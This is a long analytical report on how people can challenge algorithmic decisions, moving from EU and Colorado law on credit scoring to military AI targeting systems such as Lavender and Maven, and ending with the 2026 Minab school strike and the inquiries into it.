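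Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to a review. It also covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Robodebt's averaging followed a fixed rule written by people, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside Article 86. The GDPR could still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

Article 86's start date was 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether people can use it yet. A regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk, along with most duties for such systems, until 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is one of the affected uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The regulation did not postpone Article 86. A credit applicant could argue that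 credit scoring is already on the list and that lawmakers would have postponed the article too if they had wanted it to apply later. A bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a private bank keep its current network indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Companies that supply systems intended for public authorities, and the bodies that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

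### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then delayed and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

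The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and public benefits, so it includes many decisions that a human formally makes. An organisation must give notice that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is bad for the person, the organisation must explain in plain language, within 30 days, what was decided and what part the system played. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the types and sources of the personal data used.

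That description does not have to state the main reasons for the decision, although the attorney general must issue more detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Federal law would still require Aisha's bank to give its principal reasons. The Colorado law also requires the bank to tell her how to request her data and correct factual errors. She could correct the car loan, but she has no right to correct a prediction or score, such as the 0.82 the bank calculated from it.

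She could also ask for human review. The law requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task and consider relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also know the main factors behind the output and must not accept it by default, so a clerk who merely runs the model again would not qualify. But the organisation has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company could argue that careful reviews of small loans cost too much.

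Under Colorado's law, a company may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. In the EU, a regulator or court would decide whether the secret outweighed the person's interest, but Colorado's law sets up no such procedure. It also doesn't create a new right for individuals to sue. The attorney general enforces the law, and usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature provided $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

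| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 86 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026, but perhaps unusable until December 2027 | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| Decisions made by a human using a score | Access to data, but usually no right to the logic or to contest | Covered if the use is high-risk | Covered if the score materially influences the decision |
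| Explanation | The logic, for solely automated decisions | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The decision and the system's role |
| Human review | Yes, for permitted solely automated decisions | No | Where commercially reasonable |
| Trade secrets | A regulator or court weighs them | No specific rule in the article | The company may withhold them but must say so |

Under France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, citizens can ask public bodies which data an algorithm used in their case and how it weighted them, even if the algorithm only supported a human decision. Such an answer would have revealed Robodebt's averaging to anyone who asked.

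The rights in the table mainly help the person who uses them, and none requires an organisation to look for others affected by the same fault. A separate GDPR principle comes closer, because it requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, even if nobody has complained. A regulator could use it to make a bank check its other files for loans that customers have paid off, but only after learning that the bank had a problem.

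## Who can challenge an AI recommendation in a military operation?

Only people who know a strike is coming can stop a mistaken one in time, and nearly all of them work for the armed forces. Someone whom an army wrongly picks as a target isn't told and can't appeal before the strike, whereas Aisha can dispute the bank's refusal after it happens and may still get her mortgage. Investigators, legislatures, journalists and relatives can challenge the strike afterwards, but they can win at most an admission, compensation or a fix that protects other people.

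Much of the AI used in military operations is in decision support systems, which combine data such as satellite images and phone signals and recommend actions, but don't fire weapons. According to the magazine India Strategic, the UN Secretary-General noted in a June 2025 report that armed forces had already used AI to generate strike recommendations, and that some systems kept databases linking people to armed groups. If an officer approves a strike that AI recommended, the approval is called an AI-augmented decision.

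### From sensor to strike

Suppose a system recommends a strike on a house because a phone has spent the past three nights there. The system's database lists the phone as a bomb-maker's, but he sold it in the spring and a shopkeeper now uses it. Like the car loan on Aisha's file, the entry was once correct and nobody has updated it. What happens next differs between armed forces, but it usually includes some version of the following steps.

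| Step | Who could object | What they would need to see | What may withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors locate the phone and film the house | Sensor operator | How precise the location is, and who goes in and out | Different teams handle signals and video |
| Software links the phone to the bomb-maker and scores the match | Data manager, developer | The date and source of the link, and the model's error rate | Classification, vendor secrecy, complexity |
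| An analyst checks the match | Analyst | The records behind the score | Volume of cases, merged outputs |
| A legal adviser assesses the attack | Legal adviser | How certain the identification is, and how many civilians are nearby | A summary that omits doubts |
| A commander decides | Commander | Other people's objections, and the cost of waiting | Time pressure |
| A crew carries out the strike | Crew | A live picture, and authority to stop | Seconds to act, or a lost connection |
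| Assessors examine the damage | Assessors, later investigators | Who died, and the original recommendation | Secrecy, no access to the site |

The date of the database entry could save the shopkeeper, but it may be lost early in this process. The analyst might see only a 90% match, and the legal adviser might get a summary stating that the bomb-maker sleeps in the house. She has to judge whether the bomb-maker is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Without the date, she could reason correctly on both points and still approve an attack on the shopkeeper.

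AI can also reduce the number of people who look at the evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, commissioned a report on this from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which comments on his findings, notes that a complex system can combine several analyses that people used to do separately. The user can then only approve or reject the final plan.

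Suppose four people used to check the evidence independently, and each had a 30% chance of noticing that the phone entry was old. At least one of them would notice it 76% of the time. If software takes over three of the jobs and doesn't check the date, the chance falls to 30%. Keeping all four people helps little if they all read the same summary and it leaves out the date.

### Why insiders may not see the mistake

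When a model is complex, its user can't see how it reached its score. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. The user can't tell from that figure whether the model recognised the gun or merely the kind of field where tanks usually park. Older systems that follow rules written by people are easier to check, but they handle fewer situations.

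Military secrecy hides the evidence, sometimes from people on the same side. An informant may have linked the phone to the bomb-maker, and the army may let only a few officers know who the informant is or when he last reported. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds a model that is already opaque, so outsiders can't verify how it works. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) had to infer the likely uses of some systems from public information.

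Armed forces also buy systems from companies that keep their methods secret, as Houston's school district did. A supplier's choices of training data and object categories can affect whether an army can use the system lawfully. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) warns that states may rely too heavily on suppliers to get those choices right.

Even when nobody wants to hide information, it may not reach the people who need it. In April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, although the charity had coordinated its movements with the army. The army said the details had not reached the team that carried out the strike. That team would not have learned about the convoy from an explanation of a targeting model. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also raised questions about old database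 entries.

The speed and number of decisions make it harder for people to use the information they do have. Holland Michel cites estimates that finding and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, needed about 20 people for work that had taken some 2,000 during the Iraq war. The corps hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

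### The reports about Lavender

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

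The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The officers said they could then adopt its list without examining the raw intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would not reveal whether he was a civilian. Reviewing the list at 20 seconds a name would take about 206 hours. If 20 analysts divided the list, spent an hour on each name and worked 40 hours a week, they would need about 46 weeks. The army could have done a fuller review, but it would have had to delay strikes, assign more people or consider fewer targets.

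The officers said some errors came from phones that militants had passed on to other people. Others came from the training data, which one source said included civil defence workers among the examples of Hamas operatives. An analyst reviewing one man's file might discover the first kind of error, but would need to see how the developers had labelled their data to find the second.

The officers also said that, to save time, the army had stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants marked by AI. They often didn't know whether the target had died or how many civilians had been killed. If this is true, the army had no regular way to learn from its mistakes about these people.

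The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly right, because an army can require independent checks that its officers don't carry out. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and which files they opened would help settle the dispute. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, an article on transparency and military AI, notes that Israel has provided little information about how its systems work.

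### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the Associated Press published an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a mistake he had caught. Several people's files contained a spreadsheet labelled "finals" in Arabic, which listed at least 1,000 students taking exams. In some files, it was the only incriminating evidence. The officer said these people could otherwise have ended up as suspects. He could catch the mistake because he had the spreadsheet itself. The Israeli military told the news agency that analysts use AI to help identify targets but examine them independently with senior officers.

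Russian jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its operator, so some drones use AI for the last part of the flight, after a person has chosen the target. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The higher hit rate doesn't show whether operators choose the right targets. If an operator picks the wrong vehicle and the link then fails, he can't call the drone back.

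According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues, Clearview AI has also offered Ukraine a facial recognition system, and claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. They consider the system's overall reliability unclear. A soldier who wanted to dispute a match would need to know how often the system confuses people in poor light, and would need another way to confirm the person's identity.

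Suppliers sometimes object to how armed forces use their products. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that it was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. The Pentagon has tried to limit such objections. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would make AI vendors accept any lawful use of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* links this change to growing unease in the Senate. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models weren't reliable enough. A supplier may know more than anyone else about how its model fails, but it seldom sees individual targets.

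### The Red Cross: users must foresee the effects

The ICRC's strictest demands concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, argues that the law already requires users to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty, so they need to understand its sensors, the kind of target it looks for and how it might go wrong. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if it is too opaque for users to make that prediction. It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user can't "understand, predict and explain", as well as those that target people.

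The ICRC accepts decision support systems if people remain able to challenge them. It asks developers to show users how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight each dataset has and how current the data is. In the invented case, the screen would show that the phone's owner was last confirmed seven months ago, a detail that many explanations of the model's score would leave out.

More information doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the error, as the experiments with clinicians and apartment prices showed. The ICRC partly allows for this by warning against overwhelming users and recommending that they have time to think and a second source for cross-checking. It also wants developers to test how people behave with the system, including their automation bias. The second source would probably help the shopkeeper most, because an analyst who spent an afternoon watching the video might see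 that the man in the house opens a shop every morning.

The information a system shows a commander can also affect how investigators later judge him. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, notes that AI doesn't change the legal rules on attacks, but it shapes what commanders can anticipate and compare beforehand. If a system has no data on a pumping station, for instance, a commander may not foresee that destroying a nearby power line would cut off a town's water. He might then truthfully say that nothing he was shown indicated the harm. Geairon therefore wants transparency and legal discipline in how armed forces use these systems.

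### Wood: familiarity can matter more than explanations

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks the ICRC and others overrate explanations. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that a soldier needs to predict what a system will do, which doesn't require knowing why. Many missiles that home in on radar signals have no AI, and soldiers learn from training when such weapons work and when they don't.

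Wood argues that an explanation has no value during an attack by an unsupervised weapon, because nobody is there to read it. Nobody can explain all the weapon's decisions in advance either, because they depend on details such as the angle of approach and the light. A complete list of possible reasons would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out something important.

If there is a supervisor, an explanation could reach him in time, but he may have only seconds to read it. A short explanation may omit the factor that caused the system's error, while a full one may require an engineer's training to understand. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it.

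Wood proposes that soldiers work with an AI system the way a handler works with a dog. His dog, Buddy, sniffs in at least six ways, and Wood can tell whether Buddy thinks there might be food nearby or knows there is and is trying to find it. A stranger would struggle to do this from a written description, because they might read that the sniffing gets faster without learning how fast it usually is. An animal psychologist might know more about dogs in general but be worse than Wood at predicting what Buddy will do.

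In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) adds that people can trust a system in one respect and not in another. A system may find and hit vehicles reliably but take no account of nearby civilians. Another may strike less often because it holds back when the target is unclear. A soldier can learn these differences by testing both systems, even if both are opaque.

Wood's main historical example is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between combat units. He doubts that explanations would have helped. The ship's recordings support him on this, because they showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's systems had the correct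 information, but people misread or miscommunicated it.

Wood's case against relying on explanations during combat is strong, and it fits the experiments in which explanations seldom helped people reject wrong advice. But his alternative depends on feedback that analysts may not get. A handler gets to know a dog by seeing it make mistakes. If nobody tells an analyst which strikes killed the wrong person, he may work with a system for a year and grow more confident in it without learning when it fails. Wood assumes extensive testing, which would provide some of this feedback, but an enemy will adapt in ways that testers didn't foresee.

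The system may also change faster than people can get to know it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) acknowledge that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. Operators would then have to keep relearning how the system behaves, as a dog handler would if the dog changed that often.

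Knowing the model well also doesn't help a reviewer spot a bad record. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the human reviewer sees no weapon in the video and stops the process. Their article is about the value of human judgment, but the reviewer also needs the video. In the shopkeeper example, an experienced analyst might have a good sense of when the system misidentifies buildings and still have no reason to doubt who owns the phone.

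The ICRC and Wood disagree less about what should happen after a mistake. Wood thinks explanations help designers and troubleshooters find out why a system failed. In his 2026 article, he also accepts that opacity makes it harder to supervise operations and assess them afterwards. An army could follow his advice on training and still record enough information for engineers and investigators to trace an error.

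### How far security and speed justify opacity

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who knew that the system tracked phones could leave them at home, or plant one in a rival's house. Publishing the source of a database entry could get an informant killed. These are reasons to keep information from the enemy, and therefore from the public, but much less so to withhold an entry's age from the analyst who has to decide whether to believe the entry.

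The strength of the argument from speed depends on the target. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a delay could kill them all. The army in the invented case has already watched the house for three nights. It might lose the bomb-maker by waiting another day, but it could compare that risk with the chance that the phone has changed hands. The ICRC notes that militaries themselves recognise "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

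### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The ICRC argues that weapons reviews must also cover decision support systems that are part of how an army uses its weapons, and that states should repeat the reviews after any change to how a system works.

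Reviewers can object before anyone uses the system, when there is still time to test it. They might discover that it wasn't trained on any data from cities, or that it doesn't display the age of its records. But a weapons review can show that a system is lawful to use without showing that a particular recommendation is right. The protocol also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders may not know what the reviewers examined.

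### US policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version makes senior officials responsible for overseeing the development, testing and use of these weapons. Software that recommends a target to an officer largely falls outside the directive because the officer makes the choice, but other military rules and the laws of war still apply.

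It is hard to tell how well the oversight works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of unsuccessful attempts to learn how the Pentagon was applying the new process. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the Pentagon still largely unwilling to discuss specific weapons.

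On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements and gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. That deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

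Members of Congress can challenge such changes, though a single member has limited power to force an answer. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a revision that shortened testing or restricted the judgment of commanders and operators. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published some of his six questions, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops by mistake. Congress as a whole can write requirements into law. In 2026, a Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association judged the Senate rules' prospects uncertain.

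### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts from the 128 countries involved have until 2028 to draft a text, but the governments didn't decide whether it would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Stanciuc reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

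Even a binding text might not cover systems like Lavender, because the talks concern weapons that attack without further human action. Some campaigners want broader rules. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until states meet several conditions. These include that every military AI system must be explainable and traceable, meaning that people can reconstruct how it contributed to a decision, and that systems must not work at a speed or scale their users cannot cope with. The campaign group Article 36 wants states to disclose how they use AI in targeting and what harm it causes.

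An analyst who has 72 seconds per target may not read even an excellent explanation. The condition about speed addresses this problem, but an army that thinks its enemy will ignore such a limit has a reason to reject it. This is one argument for an agreement that binds both sides.

### Oversight that keeps secrets

People with security clearance can check a strike without publishing the evidence. They might work for an inspector general, a legislative committee or another military command. They need access to the original records and should have no part in the operation they review.

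Reviewers outside the military can find evidence of a mistake, as happened after an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The strike, which didn't depend on an AI recommendation, killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon at first defended it. The New York Times then interviewed relatives and colleagues of the driver whom the military had followed, and found that he worked for an American aid group and had probably been loading water containers, not explosives. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week later.

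The Air Force's inspector general, who had not been involved, then reviewed the classified evidence. He saw a child in the video two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss at the time. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors including confirmation bias and poor communication. His full report stayed secret, but he publicly recommended giving someone in the strike team the job of challenging its assumptions. That person could object before a strike.

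Reviewers depend on good records. Investigators could establish that Flight 655 had been climbing because the Vincennes had recorded its data. For an AI recommendation, a useful decision log would include the model's version, its output and the records it used, with their dates. It would also show what the analyst saw, how long they spent on it and whether anyone objected. The army could classify the log, as long as the people whose decisions it recorded couldn't alter it.

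A log can also help reviewers tell whether analysts approve most recommendations because the system is accurate or because they check them carelessly. Suppose analysts approve 995 of 1,000 recommendations. A team with security clearance could thoroughly examine 100 of the approved cases, chosen at random. If it found ten mistakes, there would probably be about 100 among all the approved cases, and the analysts would have caught at most five. The team could do this before the strikes, and the army could publish the error rate without revealing any targets.

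Incident reporting would help the army learn from mistakes that people catch in time. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA confidentially, with some protection from penalties. If an analyst could report the "finals" spreadsheet in a similar way, the army could search for every file that contained it. Otherwise he might clear the few people whose files he happened to open and leave the same evidence in everyone else's. Analysts would be less likely to report such errors if they expected to be punished for slowing down operations.

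Reviewers with security clearance still see mainly what the military has collected. The army's records may not show that the bomb-maker sold his phone, although the shopkeeper's family could quickly explain it. Reviewers therefore need a way to receive evidence from relatives, aid groups and journalists, even if they can't disclose the evidence they already hold. In the Kabul case, reporters learned the crucial facts from people who had known the driver.

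## What went unchallenged before the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. American targeting records still labelled the building as military. An American intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, and nobody corrected the error in the almost seven years before the strike.

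### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The missiles arrived between 10.30 and 11.30 on a school day, and two hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second killed many of them. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in this war.

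Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the two lowest counts. GZERO Media reported at least 168 deaths, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites Iran's ambassador to the UN for a figure of 175. Egypt Independent quotes Iranian state media for the highest count, 182.

| Source of the count | Total dead | Children |
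|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| GZERO Media | At least 168 | "Many" |
| Iran's UN ambassador | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so some reports may have confused the two. The two lowest counts differ by only one death and are probably the most reliable, since the prosecutor's count also lists the victims by group, including 26 teachers and seven parents.

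### How the old label survived

The school building had once been inside the base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that the school had three public entrances and a painted sports field, and that its walls were now blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

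The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the fullest account of what happened to the analyst's note, which the Los Angeles Times published. The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although a government watchdog pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after the analyst's note, but none of them updated the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, passed the building to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code marking it as a military target.

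Outdated imagery is only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the military used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. But a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. If both reports are right, and the military's image was as clear as the commercial one, a careful look at it might have been enough to identify the school.

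Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the AI programme from which Maven grew, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

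The Pentagon had also removed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. By the time of the strike, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. A team of ten would have been looking for schools, unlike the targeting staff, who were looking for military sites, but we can't know whether it would have reached this building among more than 1,000 targets.

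### What is known about AI's part

The US military used AI heavily in the campaign. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described Maven as combining radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. By his account, it also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to do it, including which munitions to use. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside the system.

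American forces and their allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) puts the American total at more than 13,000 in the first 38 days and warns that this pace could overwhelm people's ability to verify targets independently.

The evidence about the school itself is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. On 19 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a partisan summary whose headline mentions only AI, although the report it summarises treats AI as one of several causes. Staff had used Maven to do in minutes what used to take hours. Some people at Central Command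 reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, but it did not flag the Minab entry.

Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The staff may have relied on Maven to find those faults when Palantir hadn't built it to do so, in which case nobody was looking for them.

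Reports disagree about whether Maven recommended the building. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that Bloomberg reported it did. Pentagon officials insist that Maven doesn't select targets independently. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. According to Futurism, so did officials quoted by the New York Times in March, who called the strike "human error" regardless of how the military had chosen the target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, but he was offering an opinion rather than evidence.

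Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because a person can make the final decision and still err by relying too much on AI. It is more useful to ask whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Officers planning by hand would have received the same wrong label, since it came from the database, but they could not have prepared so many targets so quickly. If 20 people had 12 hours to check 1,000 targets, they could spend about 14 minutes on each, compared with almost two and a half hours on each if there were only 100.

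In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often resulted from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He says AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

There was also little reason to hurry. A school building can't move, and the United States chose the day the war began. Its planners could have checked the fixed sites first, or left the doubtful ones off the first day's list.

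### Would an explanation have exposed the error?

Suppose Maven had ranked the building as a target and given a SHAP-style explanation such as "IRGC naval facility, +0.40; beside an active base, +0.25" (the weights are invented). This explanation could have been perfectly faithful to the model and still have made the strike look better founded, because its main reason repeats the wrong label. A points scorecard would also have counted the wrong label.

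A counterfactual explanation, such as "If this site were not military, it would not be a target," would at least have identified the faulty entry. But the same statement would be true of nearly every target on the list, so it would have given an analyst no reason to check this one.

Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written about Maven, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots with information about what is at each place and whether it is friendly or hostile. Unless the map also shows the date and source of that information, a dot someone confirmed last week looks the same as one nobody has confirmed for ten years.

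The analyst needed a record of where the label came from. The table shows an invented example of one, based on journalists' reporting on the site.

| Item | Entry for the Minab building |
|---|---|
| Label | IRGC naval facility |
| Newest evidence for the label | From before the dividing wall, so 2016 at the latest |
| Newest image on file | About 2019 |
| Last review | Later than 2019, no new evidence added |
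| Other records for this location | Analyst's note from 2019: site has changed |

A screen has to show the date of the evidence separately from the date of the last review. Staff had reviewed this building several times, so a screen that showed only the latest review date would have made the entry look current.

An old entry isn't necessarily wrong, since most naval bases are still naval bases ten years later. A warning about every old record could also have covered much of the list. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and the data for Iran may have been similar. The analyst's note would have been far more useful, because it contradicted the label for one particular building. Anyone who saw both the note and the label could have asked for a new photograph, much as Aisha's loan officer could have phoned the car lender.

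An explanation of the model could still help investigators. If Maven had received a recent image of the football pitch and ranked the building as a target anyway, the fault would lie partly in the model, and engineers would need to know why the image didn't prevent this. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, and Semafor's account suggests that it didn't. According to that account, people who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

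### The unpublished inquiry

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran. Within a week, early reviews were pointing to outdated intelligence, and on 11 March the New York Times published the preliminary findings about the label.

Soon after the strike, in March, 46 Democratic senators demanded an explanation. Days later, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used the AI system Maven to identify the school as a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* notes that the Pentagon opened a formal inquiry that month and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. The findings reached Central Command in April. In May, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the strike "correlated"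 with an American attack, the closest the military has come to an admission.

An official explained the later delay by saying the failures went back years and involved many layers, so they needed further study. That is a fair reason to take longer over a full report, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't confirm basic facts that newspapers had already printed. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks.

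Journalists provided some of the missing information. The Associated Press published its own reconstruction of the strike more than 120 days after the attack, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

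In its September report, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building. This doesn't mean that the Americans knew it was a school. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission found that they had acted recklessly because they had not verified the target thoroughly enough to learn what the building was. The mission considered this worse than negligence.

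Sara Hossain, the mission's chair, told the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran and had interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Satellite images and missile fragments can show where a missile came from and where it was aimed, but investigators need the military's own records to establish what each officer saw on a screen and whether anyone raised a doubt.

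### Central Command's new checks

The military changed its procedures without publishing the inquiry. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its rules on refreshing planned targets before a strike.

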